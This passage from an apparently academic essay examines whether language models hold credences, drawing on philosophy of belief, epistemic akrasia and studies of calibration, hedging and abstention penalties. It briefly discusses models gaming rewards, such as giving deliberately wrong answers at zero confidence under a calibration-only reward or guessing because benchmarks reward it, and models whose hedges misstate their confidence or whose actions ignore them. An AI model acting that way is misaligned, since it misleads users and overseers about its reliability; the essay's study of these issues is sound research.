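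Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes show that a model's internal states carry information about which statements are true. But those states would also carry this information if they were desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

They also doubt that the usual measurements would find a model's credences if it had any:

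- A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may report 0.70 on one occasion and 0.80 on the next.
- Repeating the question and counting the answers averages out the chance variation, but the count depends on settings that the user controls. The contract model would say "yes" about 95 times in 100 at a temperature of 1 and about 75 times at 2.68, with exactly the same weights. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, but they point out that we still lack an explanation of why these frequencies should match a credence.
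- Token probabilities apply to words and not to propositions. The 0.95 is the probability that the next word is "yes", and some further argument has to connect it with the claim that the clause is enforceable.

The steering experiments appeared after Keeling and Street's paper and answer part of this worry. On the account they use, a credence is a real mental state that helps explain behavior. Steering shows that changing an internal state changes what the model does, while a probe shows only that information is present. But Gemma 4 has at least two signals that influence its behavior, and they can indicate different levels of confidence. On the usual picture of belief, a single credence guides everything a person does on a question, from betting to reporting how sure she is. It is unclear which of Gemma 4's signals would be that credence, or whether it has one.

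### Fragmented belief

Some philosophers think belief is fragmented, meaning that even people lack a single set of beliefs that guides everything they do. In *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, Greco starts from the idea that to believe something is to behave in ways that make sense if it is true. Someone can do that in some tasks and not in others. He borrows Jack Marley-Payne's example of a tennis player, Serena, who wrong-foots her opponents with well-planned cross-court shots but can't explain what she is doing, and may even describe it wrongly. For the purpose of playing tennis, she knows that the shot will work, but she doesn't know it for the purpose of talking about her play.

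Fragmentation also offers an explanation of akrasia. Greco's *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* (2014) starts from two plausible claims that conflict. Epistemic akrasia always seems irrational, yet people can have justified false beliefs about any subject, presumably including what they ought to believe, and someone with such a belief could be akratic without being irrational. Greco distinguishes a system that forms beliefs through language from one that doesn't, and treats akrasia as a conflict between them, which is why it is irrational. For example, a nervous passenger may sincerely say that nothing supports her belief that the plane will crash, while her grip on the armrest shows that she still believes it.

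Kearl's *Epistemic akrasia and higher-order beliefs* (2020) objects that both conflicting beliefs can come from the linguistic system. Suppose a juror believes that she ought to trust eyewitnesses, but also believes that her evidence doesn't justify that belief. Both beliefs are about what she ought to believe, and she holds both in words. If this is akrasia, then akrasia can't consist of a conflict between a linguistic system and a nonlinguistic one.

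The objection matters for language models because it is unclear what a model's nonlinguistic system would be. Stated confidence is clearly linguistic. Token confidence is a probability the model assigns to words but doesn't assert, so it could count as either linguistic or nonlinguistic. Miranda (2022), in *Epistemic Akrasia and Constraints on the Formation of Beliefs*, instead explains akrasia by the different constraints under which people form their beliefs. This explanation fits models better, because a model answers a question immediately and rates that answer later under different conditions, whatever part language plays in them.

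Elga and Rayo don't need two systems, because they point out that information can be available for one purpose and unavailable for another. A phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name but hard to find a name from a number. *Fragmentation and Information Access* asks for an English word that ends in "mt". Most people who can't think of one know "dreamt" and would recognize it at once. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind by listing what information it can use for each purpose, without assuming that the entries will match.

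This describes part of the mismatch. A model may be able to use some information about whether an answer is right when choosing the answer but not when rating it. That would explain why token confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does in the models that answer directly. It doesn't explain the rest of Kumaran's findings, because missing information would make ratings less accurate but wouldn't by itself make them good predictors of a later choice. Something else has to influence both the rating and the later choice.

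Greco uses fragmentation to keep a ban on akrasia while allowing for cases that look like it. He thinks the evidence someone has for a given purpose can never support a claim while also supporting the view that it doesn't support that claim. But evidence available for one purpose can be misleading about evidence available for another. Chloe might reach for the unmarked clock's pointer more accurately than she can say where it is. The evidence she can put into words then leaves her unsure what evidence guides her reach. Similarly, whatever leads the contract model to answer "yes" might support a confidence of 0.95, while the information it can use to assess that answer supports a lower one. Neither body of evidence would conflict with itself.

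Fragmentation helps less when a person needs both kinds of evidence for the same task. A speaker at the Ockham Society, a philosophy seminar at Oxford, argued in 2023 that Greco's proposal fails in the central cases of disagreement and misleading higher-order evidence. Aisha's flight seems to be such a case. She needs both her gauges and the warning about oxygen to decide whether to head for Hawaii, so we can't settle what she should think by assigning them to different purposes.

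Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues more generally that talk of fragments makes theories of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory. Our only evidence that Serena's belief is fragmented is the behavior that the fragments should explain. But researchers can look inside a language model, and the separate patterns in Gemma 4 are some independent evidence of separate states, though not yet of separate beliefs. Even if a model did have fragmented beliefs, it would be unclear how to assess it, because, as Egan (2021) notes in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, philosophers have yet to work out what makes a fragmented believer rational.

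### From two numbers to akrasia

Even if the contract model's 0.95 and 0.70 were both credences, holding both would be inconsistent but not akratic, because both would be about whether the clause is enforceable and neither would be a judgment about the evidence. The inconsistency would be much like the one in a sentence Miranda quotes from the philosopher David Owens, "I believe Jones is innocent but he is guilty".

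Suppose the model also says, "My evidence does not justify that answer." Agolli argues that this still isn't enough, because the model may have produced the answer and the criticism only because it received two different prompts. The answer counts as a belief only if it serves as a premise in the model's further reasoning and guides what it does. The criticism counts as a judgment about that belief only if it affects how the model reports its answer and whether it asks someone to check it. The contract model would meet these conditions if it drafted its letter to the employer assuming the clause was enforceable, but marked the point as unproven and asked for a lawyer's opinion.

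Agolli proposes a test for whether two such states are separate. The test borrows double dissociation from neuropsychology, where researchers conclude that two abilities depend on different mechanisms if each can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a reviewer with a good record has warned the contract model that its reasoning about contracts is usually defective. The model accepts the warning but keeps its answer. A researcher then makes two changes, one at a time.

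| Change | Model keeps "yes" | Model judges its evidence inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the internal signal behind "yes", with the same warning | Less often | As often as before |
| Give the reviewer a worse record, with the same strong signal | As often as before | Less often |

If the model responded like this, its answer and its self-assessment would depend on different things. If both changed each time, we would have more reason to think the model had a single attitude and expressed it inconsistently. The test matters for Agolli's larger argument that an agent can sometimes do better by keeping conclusions it judges unjustified, which holds only if the two processes use different information.

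Passing the test would not be enough to establish akrasia, because the test shows only that two states are separate. A car's speedometer and fuel gauge would pass a similar test, since each can change while the other stays the same. It is reasonable to call the states a belief and a judgment about that belief only if they also meet the conditions about reasoning and action.

The test may also be hard to carry out because changing one signal can disturb others. The patterns for stated confidence and token confidence overlapped heavily in Gemma 3 and moderately in Gemma 4. Kumaran's steering experiment changed internal signals and measured how often Gemma 4 abstained, but not whether the model's ratings stayed the same. The model also received no warnings from a reviewer and was never asked whether its evidence justified its answer.

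The existing results show little sign of akrasia. An akratic model would keep committing to answers that it judged unjustified, but the models in these experiments tended to withhold the answers they rated low. A better place to look for akrasia would be the answers that a model rates low but commits to anyway. A researcher could ask the model whether its evidence justifies each one, then apply Agolli's two changes to those it labels unjustified.

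## Models trained to hedge whatever their confidence

A developer can train the contract model to hedge unprompted, so that it writes "I am about 70% sure that the clause is enforceable" while its token confidence stays at 0.95. The model might then be deferring to its error record, contradicting itself, or just using phrasing it learned in training. The most plausible explanation depends partly on what kind of hedging the training produced.

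### Three habits of hedging

We can distinguish three habits by what the wording depends on:

- **Faithful hedging** follows the model's confidence in each answer. The contract model would write "almost certainly" at 0.95 and "probably" at 0.80.
- **Record-based hedging** follows the error record in each field. The model would write "about 70% sure" after every legal answer and "about 99% sure" after every geography answer.
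- **Constant hedging** is the same everywhere. The model would write "about 70% sure" after every answer, whatever the subject.

To compare the models, suppose a user believes each hedge. A lawyer's check again costs 10 and an uncaught mistake costs 100, so the user buys a check whenever the stated chance of a mistake is above 10%. The table shows the total cost over 100 legal answers for the contract model (Model A) and for Model B, which was right on 38 of the 40 answers it gave with 0.95 confidence and 32 of the 60 it gave with 0.53 confidence.

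| Hedging | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1,600 | 800 |
| Record-based | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Faithful hedging helps Model B's user, who can skip 40 checks and miss only two mistakes. It hurts Model A's user, who also skips 40 checks but misses ten mistakes. If the developer first corrected Model A's confidence to 0.75 and 0.67, its user would check everything and pay 1,000.

On law questions, constant hedging costs the user the same as hedging based on the model's record, because the model uses the same words in both cases. But with constant hedging, the user would also spend 2,000 checking 200 geography answers, only two of which are wrong.

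A constant hedge gives no information about which answers are wrong, because the model attaches it to all 30 wrong legal answers and all 70 right ones. A hedged answer therefore has a 30% chance of being wrong, the same as before the user read the hedge. If the model had hedged 24 of the wrong answers and 14 of the right ones, 63% of the hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 10% of the others. Within a single field, record-based hedging is just as uninformative. A new user does learn the model's error rate in law from it, but a single notice at the top of the page would provide the same information.

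Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, recommend faithful hedging instead of withholding doubtful answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If it hedged instead, it could give those answers as hypotheses for the user to check.

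### How closely wording follows confidence

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared how sure a model was with how sure it sounded. They had GPT-4 judge political statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked. To score the wording, they trained models on 800 texts that people had rated for assertiveness. The scores from their GPT-4o-based model agreed well with people's impressions but had little relation to internal confidence. When internal confidence was low, the explanations still sounded far too sure.

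They define good expression of confidence in two ways, as agreement with the model's internal confidence (faithfulness) and as agreement with its actual reliability (accuracy). These can conflict. In the contract example, "95% sure" would match the model's token confidence, but "75% sure" would match its record.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a score for faithfulness alone, which compares how decisive a model's wording sounds with its confidence and averages the results over different levels of confidence. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. But if the score for each answer is 1 minus the gap between wording and confidence, a model that always hedged with "about 50% sure" would score 0.75 over evenly spread confidence levels. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't establish that a model's wording follows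 its confidence.

A model might also use hedges consistently but differently from people, so that its "perhaps" always meant a confidence of 0.9. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new responses did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge.

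The models' average confidence was similar across hedges, although their confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. The averages also changed between datasets. GPT-5's average for a hedge on one dataset differed from its confidence in new sentences with that hedge by 0.11 when the sentences came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when they came from others. The differences for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence also varied least between hedges, so large differences were less likely.

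Most models' hedges kept roughly the same order from one dataset to another, but this was partly because the comparison counted "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, so whether that model hedged at all was more informative than which hedge it chose. Most models also used the same hedge at lower confidence on datasets where they got fewer answers right. A user who had learned what "probably" meant in a model's geography answers could therefore misread it in a legal one.

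These models were told to hedge when uncertain, so the results don't show how often they would hedge unprompted. The results do suggest that current models' hedging only loosely matches their confidence, even if we let each model decide what its hedging words mean.

### What preference training rewards

Developers often fine-tune a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, or on the scores of another model trained to predict those choices. Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that users prefer decisive answers. That preference may partly explain why models trained this way sound decisive. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Jixuan Leng and others for the related idea that such training can reward confident rhetoric regardless of accuracy.

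*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) cites a finding by Katherine Tian and others that when models were trained on human preferences, their stated confidences were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Preference training may therefore damage a model's token probabilities but leave it able to give a sensible confidence estimate when asked.

Preference training is poorly suited to teaching faithful hedging, because the people comparing answers see only the text. They can reward more or less hedging, but they can't reward hedging for matching the model's internal confidence. If they prefer assertive answers, the model will learn to sound sure. If they prefer legal answers with a disclaimer, it could learn to add one to every legal answer.

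Training a model to imitate example answers has a similar problem. Yona and colleagues note that the examples are fixed, while the right hedge depends on what the model currently knows. A model trained to write "I don't know" about a fact it knows learns to express doubt it doesn't have. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

Hedges can help users. Liu and Cohan cite studies in which verbal expressions of confidence helped people judge a model's credibility and made people and AI more accurate when working together. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, individuals interpret such expressions as different probabilities depending on context and expertise, although averages over large groups are fairly consistent. They also warn that users may doubt accurate information if a confident model hedges. Hedges presumably help only if they vary with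 reliability, since a user who sees the same caveat after every answer has little reason to keep reading it.

Yona and colleagues respond to the worry that hedging annoys users by saying that a model can hedge one specific point, such as a date or a line of code. The contract model could hedge the sentence about the court's case law and leave the rest of its letter unqualified.

### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

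Damani and colleagues trained a model to state accurate confidence by including its accuracy in the reward. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. They asked the model to state a confidence *q* as well, and used the reward

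*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the chance that the answer is right is *p*. The expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance that it is right. In the contract example, *p* is 0.75 for answers with a token confidence of 0.95. Stating 0.75 gives an average reward of 0.5625, and stating 0.95 gives 0.5225.

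An accurate confidence earns *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were for calibration alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the combined reward, doing this earns 0, less than any answer that has some chance of being right and is given with an accurate confidence.

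The logarithmic score also favors accurate confidence, but its larger penalties can still make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest attempt. If the contract model had a 50% chance of being right and said so, its expected reward would be 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares their reward with the usual one on similar questions and on six other datasets.

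| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The AUROC of 0.69 matters as much as the low ECE because it shows the model hadn't just learned to state its average accuracy every time. Part of the improvement came from written reasoning about uncertainty, since ECE on similar questions rose to 0.09 when the model had to skip this reasoning. When the model trained with the usual reward was asked to reason about its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

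The method worked less well on unfamiliar questions. When Damani and colleagues collected several conflicting answers to the same question, the stated confidences often added up to more than 100%, as if the contract model had been 70% sure that the clause was enforceable and 60% sure that it wasn't.

The same reward could produce record-based hedging in a model with little other evidence of whether an answer was right. If the contract model stated its overall accuracy, 0.89, for each of its 100 legal and 200 geography answers, its average squared error would be 0.095. Using a separate figure for each field would reduce the error to 0.077. Splitting the legal figure into 0.75 and 0.67, to match the two levels of token confidence, would reduce it by less than 0.001 more. Training would therefore strongly reward the model for learning which field it was in, but hardly at all for learning to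 distinguish between its legal answers.

### Training as deference

The contract model doesn't remember its 100 earlier answers. The developer graded them, and the results reach the model through training. Similarly, a hospital may teach residents to ask for a second opinion on doses after a long shift, based on records they have never seen. A resident who follows this rule is deferring to evidence about her reliability, even though someone else collected it.

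Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) offers an argument for this kind of training. She distinguishes how good a plan is to follow from how good it is to make. A vacation on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who planned a moon vacation would probably end up spending it at home. Similarly, the best plan for Aisha to follow is to believe what her gauges support, but half the time, pilots at her altitude who make that plan will be 99% confident of something false.

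Schoenfield proves that the calibrationist plan is the best one to make. If a pilot has a chance *r* of reaching the right conclusion and plans to be *x* confident in whatever she concludes, her expected accuracy is highest when *x* equals *r*. This holds for any measure of accuracy on which expected accuracy, calculated from any set of probabilities, is highest for that same set. Squared error is one such measure, so Damani and colleagues' reward favors accurate confidence for the same reason. In the contract example, compromising by stating 0.85 instead of 0.75 raises the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1975.

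Schoenfield's earlier paper, *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015), describes a case even closer to a developer's situation. A perfectly rational agent chooses how to program a robot that will form beliefs from whatever evidence it receives. The program fully determines how the robot responds to each body of evidence, so the agent should choose the best plan to follow. Training gives a developer much less control. A developer who trained the contract model to state what the law supports would get a model that output "95% sure" and was right 75% of the time. So the developer should judge the plan by the model it is likely to produce.

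The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Horowitz that if we judge plans by their consequences, the best plan might be to have a sandwich before reasoning, which rational belief doesn't require. A developer could similarly improve the contract model's accuracy by having it look up the statute. The developer has good reason to do this, but the benefit would not show that the model's present evidence requires any particular confidence. Schoenfield's argument may therefore justify the training without showing that the trained model is rational.

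Horowitz's other objection is that different people may do best with different plans, and the same is true of models. Model A should output "75% sure" where Model B should output "95% sure", and a model that overreacted to warnings might do best to ignore mild ones. This is a serious problem for a general theory of rational belief, but less so for a developer who can measure each model. It still counts against training every model to hedge by the same amount.

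Schoenfield's later paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines what follows if we treat our own reasoning as an instrument. If an instrument does no better than chance, we should go back to the probability we had before reading it. Suppose 80% of clauses like this one are enforceable and the model's legal answers are no better than coin flips. The right confidence in "yes" is then 80%, and a model trained to answer "50-50" about such clauses would be hedging too much.

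The paper also argues that this approach can't accommodate rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. A developer doesn't need that kind of uncertainty to correct a model's stated confidence, only the model's record of right and wrong answers. Hedging based on that record therefore doesn't commit the model to any opinion about whether its evidence supports its answers, so if it is deference, it need not be akratic.

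### Sounding unsure and acting sure

The argument against calling this deference is that the model may hedge and then act as if it hadn't. Suppose the contract model writes "I am about 70% sure", then drafts an unqualified letter to the employer and declines the lawyer's review. Declining the review makes sense only if the model's confidence is above 0.90. Similarly, a resident who asked for a second opinion but gave the injection without waiting for it would not be deferring to her record.

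The hedge can also mislead a user about how consistently the model gives its answer. Yona and colleagues want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might give a conflicting one. The contract model would answer "yes" about 95 times in 100, so "about 70% sure" is unfaithful by this standard, even though it is a better guide to the law than "95% sure". The model could avoid the problem by reporting both facts: "I would give this answer nearly every time, but only three in four answers like it have been right."

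Even so, this inconsistency isn't akrasia, because "about 70% sure" is about the clause, not the model's evidence. Training could also produce a sentence about the evidence, such as "I do not have good enough grounds to be this sure". The model would be akratic only if that sentence expressed a real judgment and the model's confidence in the clause stayed at 0.95.

### The hedge as a manner of speaking

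Perhaps the trained hedge doesn't express a belief. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites the linguist Bruce Fraser for the idea that hedges let speakers show how far they commit themselves to a statement. People often limit their commitment for reasons other than doubt. A lawyer who adds "this is not legal advice" to an email may be certain of every word in it. A model might also hedge because errors could have serious consequences, without being any less confident.

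This explanation fits constant hedging best. If a model writes "this may be wrong" after both a difficult legal answer and the name of France's capital, the phrase probably reflects its beliefs no more than "Yours sincerely" reflects a letter writer's. The model would then be neither akratic nor deferring to its track record. But users who took the phrase as a report of doubt would be misled, so this explanation doesn't excuse the developer.

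The idea that models hedge out of habit, whatever their confidence, is less convincing for the model that Damani and colleagues trained, whose stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But a model that hedged out of habit whenever it saw a rare name would also hedge more often when it was wrong, even if the hedge had no connection to its confidence. We therefore need to know what causes the hedge and what else changes with it.

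### Observations that would separate the readings

A researcher could measure the confidence behind a model's choices by raising the price of the lawyer's check until the model stopped buying it. If a mistake costs 100, a model acting on a confidence of 0.95 should pay up to 5 for the check, and one acting on 0.75 should pay up to 25. The researcher could then tell the model that newly graded answers have improved its record at this level from 30 right out of 40 to 36 out of 40. The three readings predict different results.

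| Observation | Deference | Akrasia | Manner of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price it pays for a check | About 25 | About 5 | About 5 |
| Highest price after the better record | About 10 | About 5 | About 5 |
| Hedge after the better record | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged |
| "Does your evidence justify your confidence?" | Yes, at 0.75 | No, however one asks | Varies with the wording |

The better record has to change the model's choices as well as its words, because a model could copy "90%" from the prompt into its answer. Agolli's standard also requires an akratic model's criticism of its evidence to affect what it does. The researcher should use choices that the model hasn't practiced in training, because a model that had learned to buy a lawyer's review after every legal answer might buy one at any price.

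The studies described here measured what models wrote and how often they were right, but not whether they acted on their hedges. Damani and colleagues found that a vote among a model's answers was more accurate when answers with higher stated confidence counted for more. But it was the voting procedure that used the model's doubt to make a decision, and the model itself might still have written the unqualified letter.

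## Models told what a wrong answer costs

A wrong answer about the contract clause might lead to an awkward email or a lost lawsuit. The stakes clearly matter to whether a model should answer at all. It is less clear that a model with the same evidence should sound less sure because a lawsuit is at stake.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, −*L* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

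*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when

*p* ≥ *L* / (1 + *L*)

At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the legal model should answer if its confidence is 0.95 and abstain if it is 0.75. At a token confidence of 0.95, 75% of its answers are right, and the last column of the table gives its actual average score for answering, calculated from that accuracy.

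| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Decision at 0.95 | Decision at 0.75 | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answer | Answer | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answer | Either | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | Answer | Abstain | −1.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | Abstain | Abstain | −24.25 |

The model's error record affects its decision only at penalties between 3 and 19. In that range, a model that keeps its confidence at 0.95 will answer and lose points, while one that lowers it to 0.75 will abstain. At a penalty of 10, giving all 40 of those answers would earn 30 points and lose 100.

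Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to classify. With only two possible answers, as in the contract example, abstaining can help only at penalties above 1, because one answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule on a different scale, and points out that it gives a model a reason to abstain when unsure but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

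### Stated penalties and models' decisions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models this scoring rule, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models could give an answer with a numerical confidence or write "ABSTAIN", and they had to work out the threshold for themselves. The questions came from grade-school math, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

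The models' stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, as it should, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But their abstention rates barely changed either. They kept answering nearly every question, even at penalties where they should have abstained on most of the hard ones. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

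Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, counting a response as an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows four models' results on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Normalized utility is the average score divided by 1 + *L*, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Utility, model's own decisions | Utility, rule applied from outside |
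|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, but none reached 0, the score for abstaining every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are and fail to act on it. On this test, however, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Judging by its figures, Gemini 3 Flash was right about 39% of the time, though its stated confidence averaged 0.89. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 under the rule, probably because its stated confidence was usually far below the threshold, so the rule made it abstain on almost everything. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from answering fewer questions rather than from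 choosing the right ones.

Penalties also had little effect in other tests. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models about penalties of 1 to 100, and the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left the share of its answers that were wrong almost unchanged, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. But the model still answered some questions at the higher reward, when it should have abstained every time because a right answer earned only 1.

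A model that states a confidence of 0.75 and still answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 may not have compared its confidence with the threshold. These models didn't state that they ought to abstain, so their answers aren't clear evidence of akrasia in the original Greek sense of acting against one's better judgment.

### Penalties in evaluations

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this grading. They propose adding a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties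 of 1, 3 and 9 points.

They want to change the main tests of coding, science and mathematics instead of adding another test for hallucination, since developers would still choose models by their scores on the main tests. They also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that one model could do best at every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses more will do best when it is low, and one that declines to answer more often will do best when it is high.

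*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly proposes reporting scores over a range of thresholds, to show how large the penalty for an error can be before a model stops being worth consulting. The legal model's answers at 0.95 reach that point at a penalty of 3.

In a later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and the same coauthors tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about the score would have rejected it. When the question included a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

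All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the models in Wang and colleagues' tests. The prompt gave the four models the threshold, so they didn't have to calculate it, which may explain the difference. Even so, Kalai and colleagues found that without the error-reducing method, each model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Kumaran and colleagues, whose steering experiments suggested that internal confidence influences abstention, found a similar partial response in Gemma 27B. The model abstained more at higher thresholds but gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

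A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

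Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Poor confidence estimates therefore don't fully explain these models' failure to follow the rule. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on this comparison, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions still rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

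Moon's study is from November 2026, but the leading commercial models in the other studies are about a year old or older. Newer models may do better. For example, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses on Artificial Analysis's test when it doesn't know the answer, although that test doesn't vary the penalty for wrong answers.

Training changes behavior more than prompting does. Mohamadi and colleagues used the scoring rule as the reward when they trained a small model on math problems. As they raised the penalty from 0 to 10, the share of wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. But they had to train a separate model for each penalty, because a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly.

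### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a claim

A test can state a single penalty for wrong answers, but a mistake harms some users more than others, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone still has to decide how confident a model must be before it answers. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the expert or the person using the expert's advice should make this kind of decision.

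*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. They accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

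Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist uses tests to estimate the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would suit both. Applying the child's stricter standard to both would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thinks the scientist should either give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

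Like scientists who accept one standard on everyone's behalf, the math models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained apply the same standard for when to answer to every user. In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with no penalty scored 0.84 when mistakes carried no penalty and −2.36 at a penalty of 20. A model trained at a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 at a penalty of 20, but it gave up some right answers that a user with little at stake would have wanted. A calibrated probability would let each user apply their own threshold.

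Rudner had anticipated this reply. He says that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.75 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.75, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admits that his view has difficulties that may be fatal, such as the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's later defenders haven't refuted Jeffrey's objection.

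Rudner's point holds for language models. Someone has to decide whether 40 graded answers are enough to justify telling users "75%", and it would be reasonable to demand a longer record for a medical model than for one that recommends films. But high stakes are a reason to collect more answers or report a range, not to report a number lower than the record supports. A chatbot can also often ask its user what is at stake and then follow Jeffrey's other suggestion, which is to give advice for that particular use. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, the legal model could tell the user that its answer is 75% likely to be right and advise against relying on it.

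### Pragmatic encroachment

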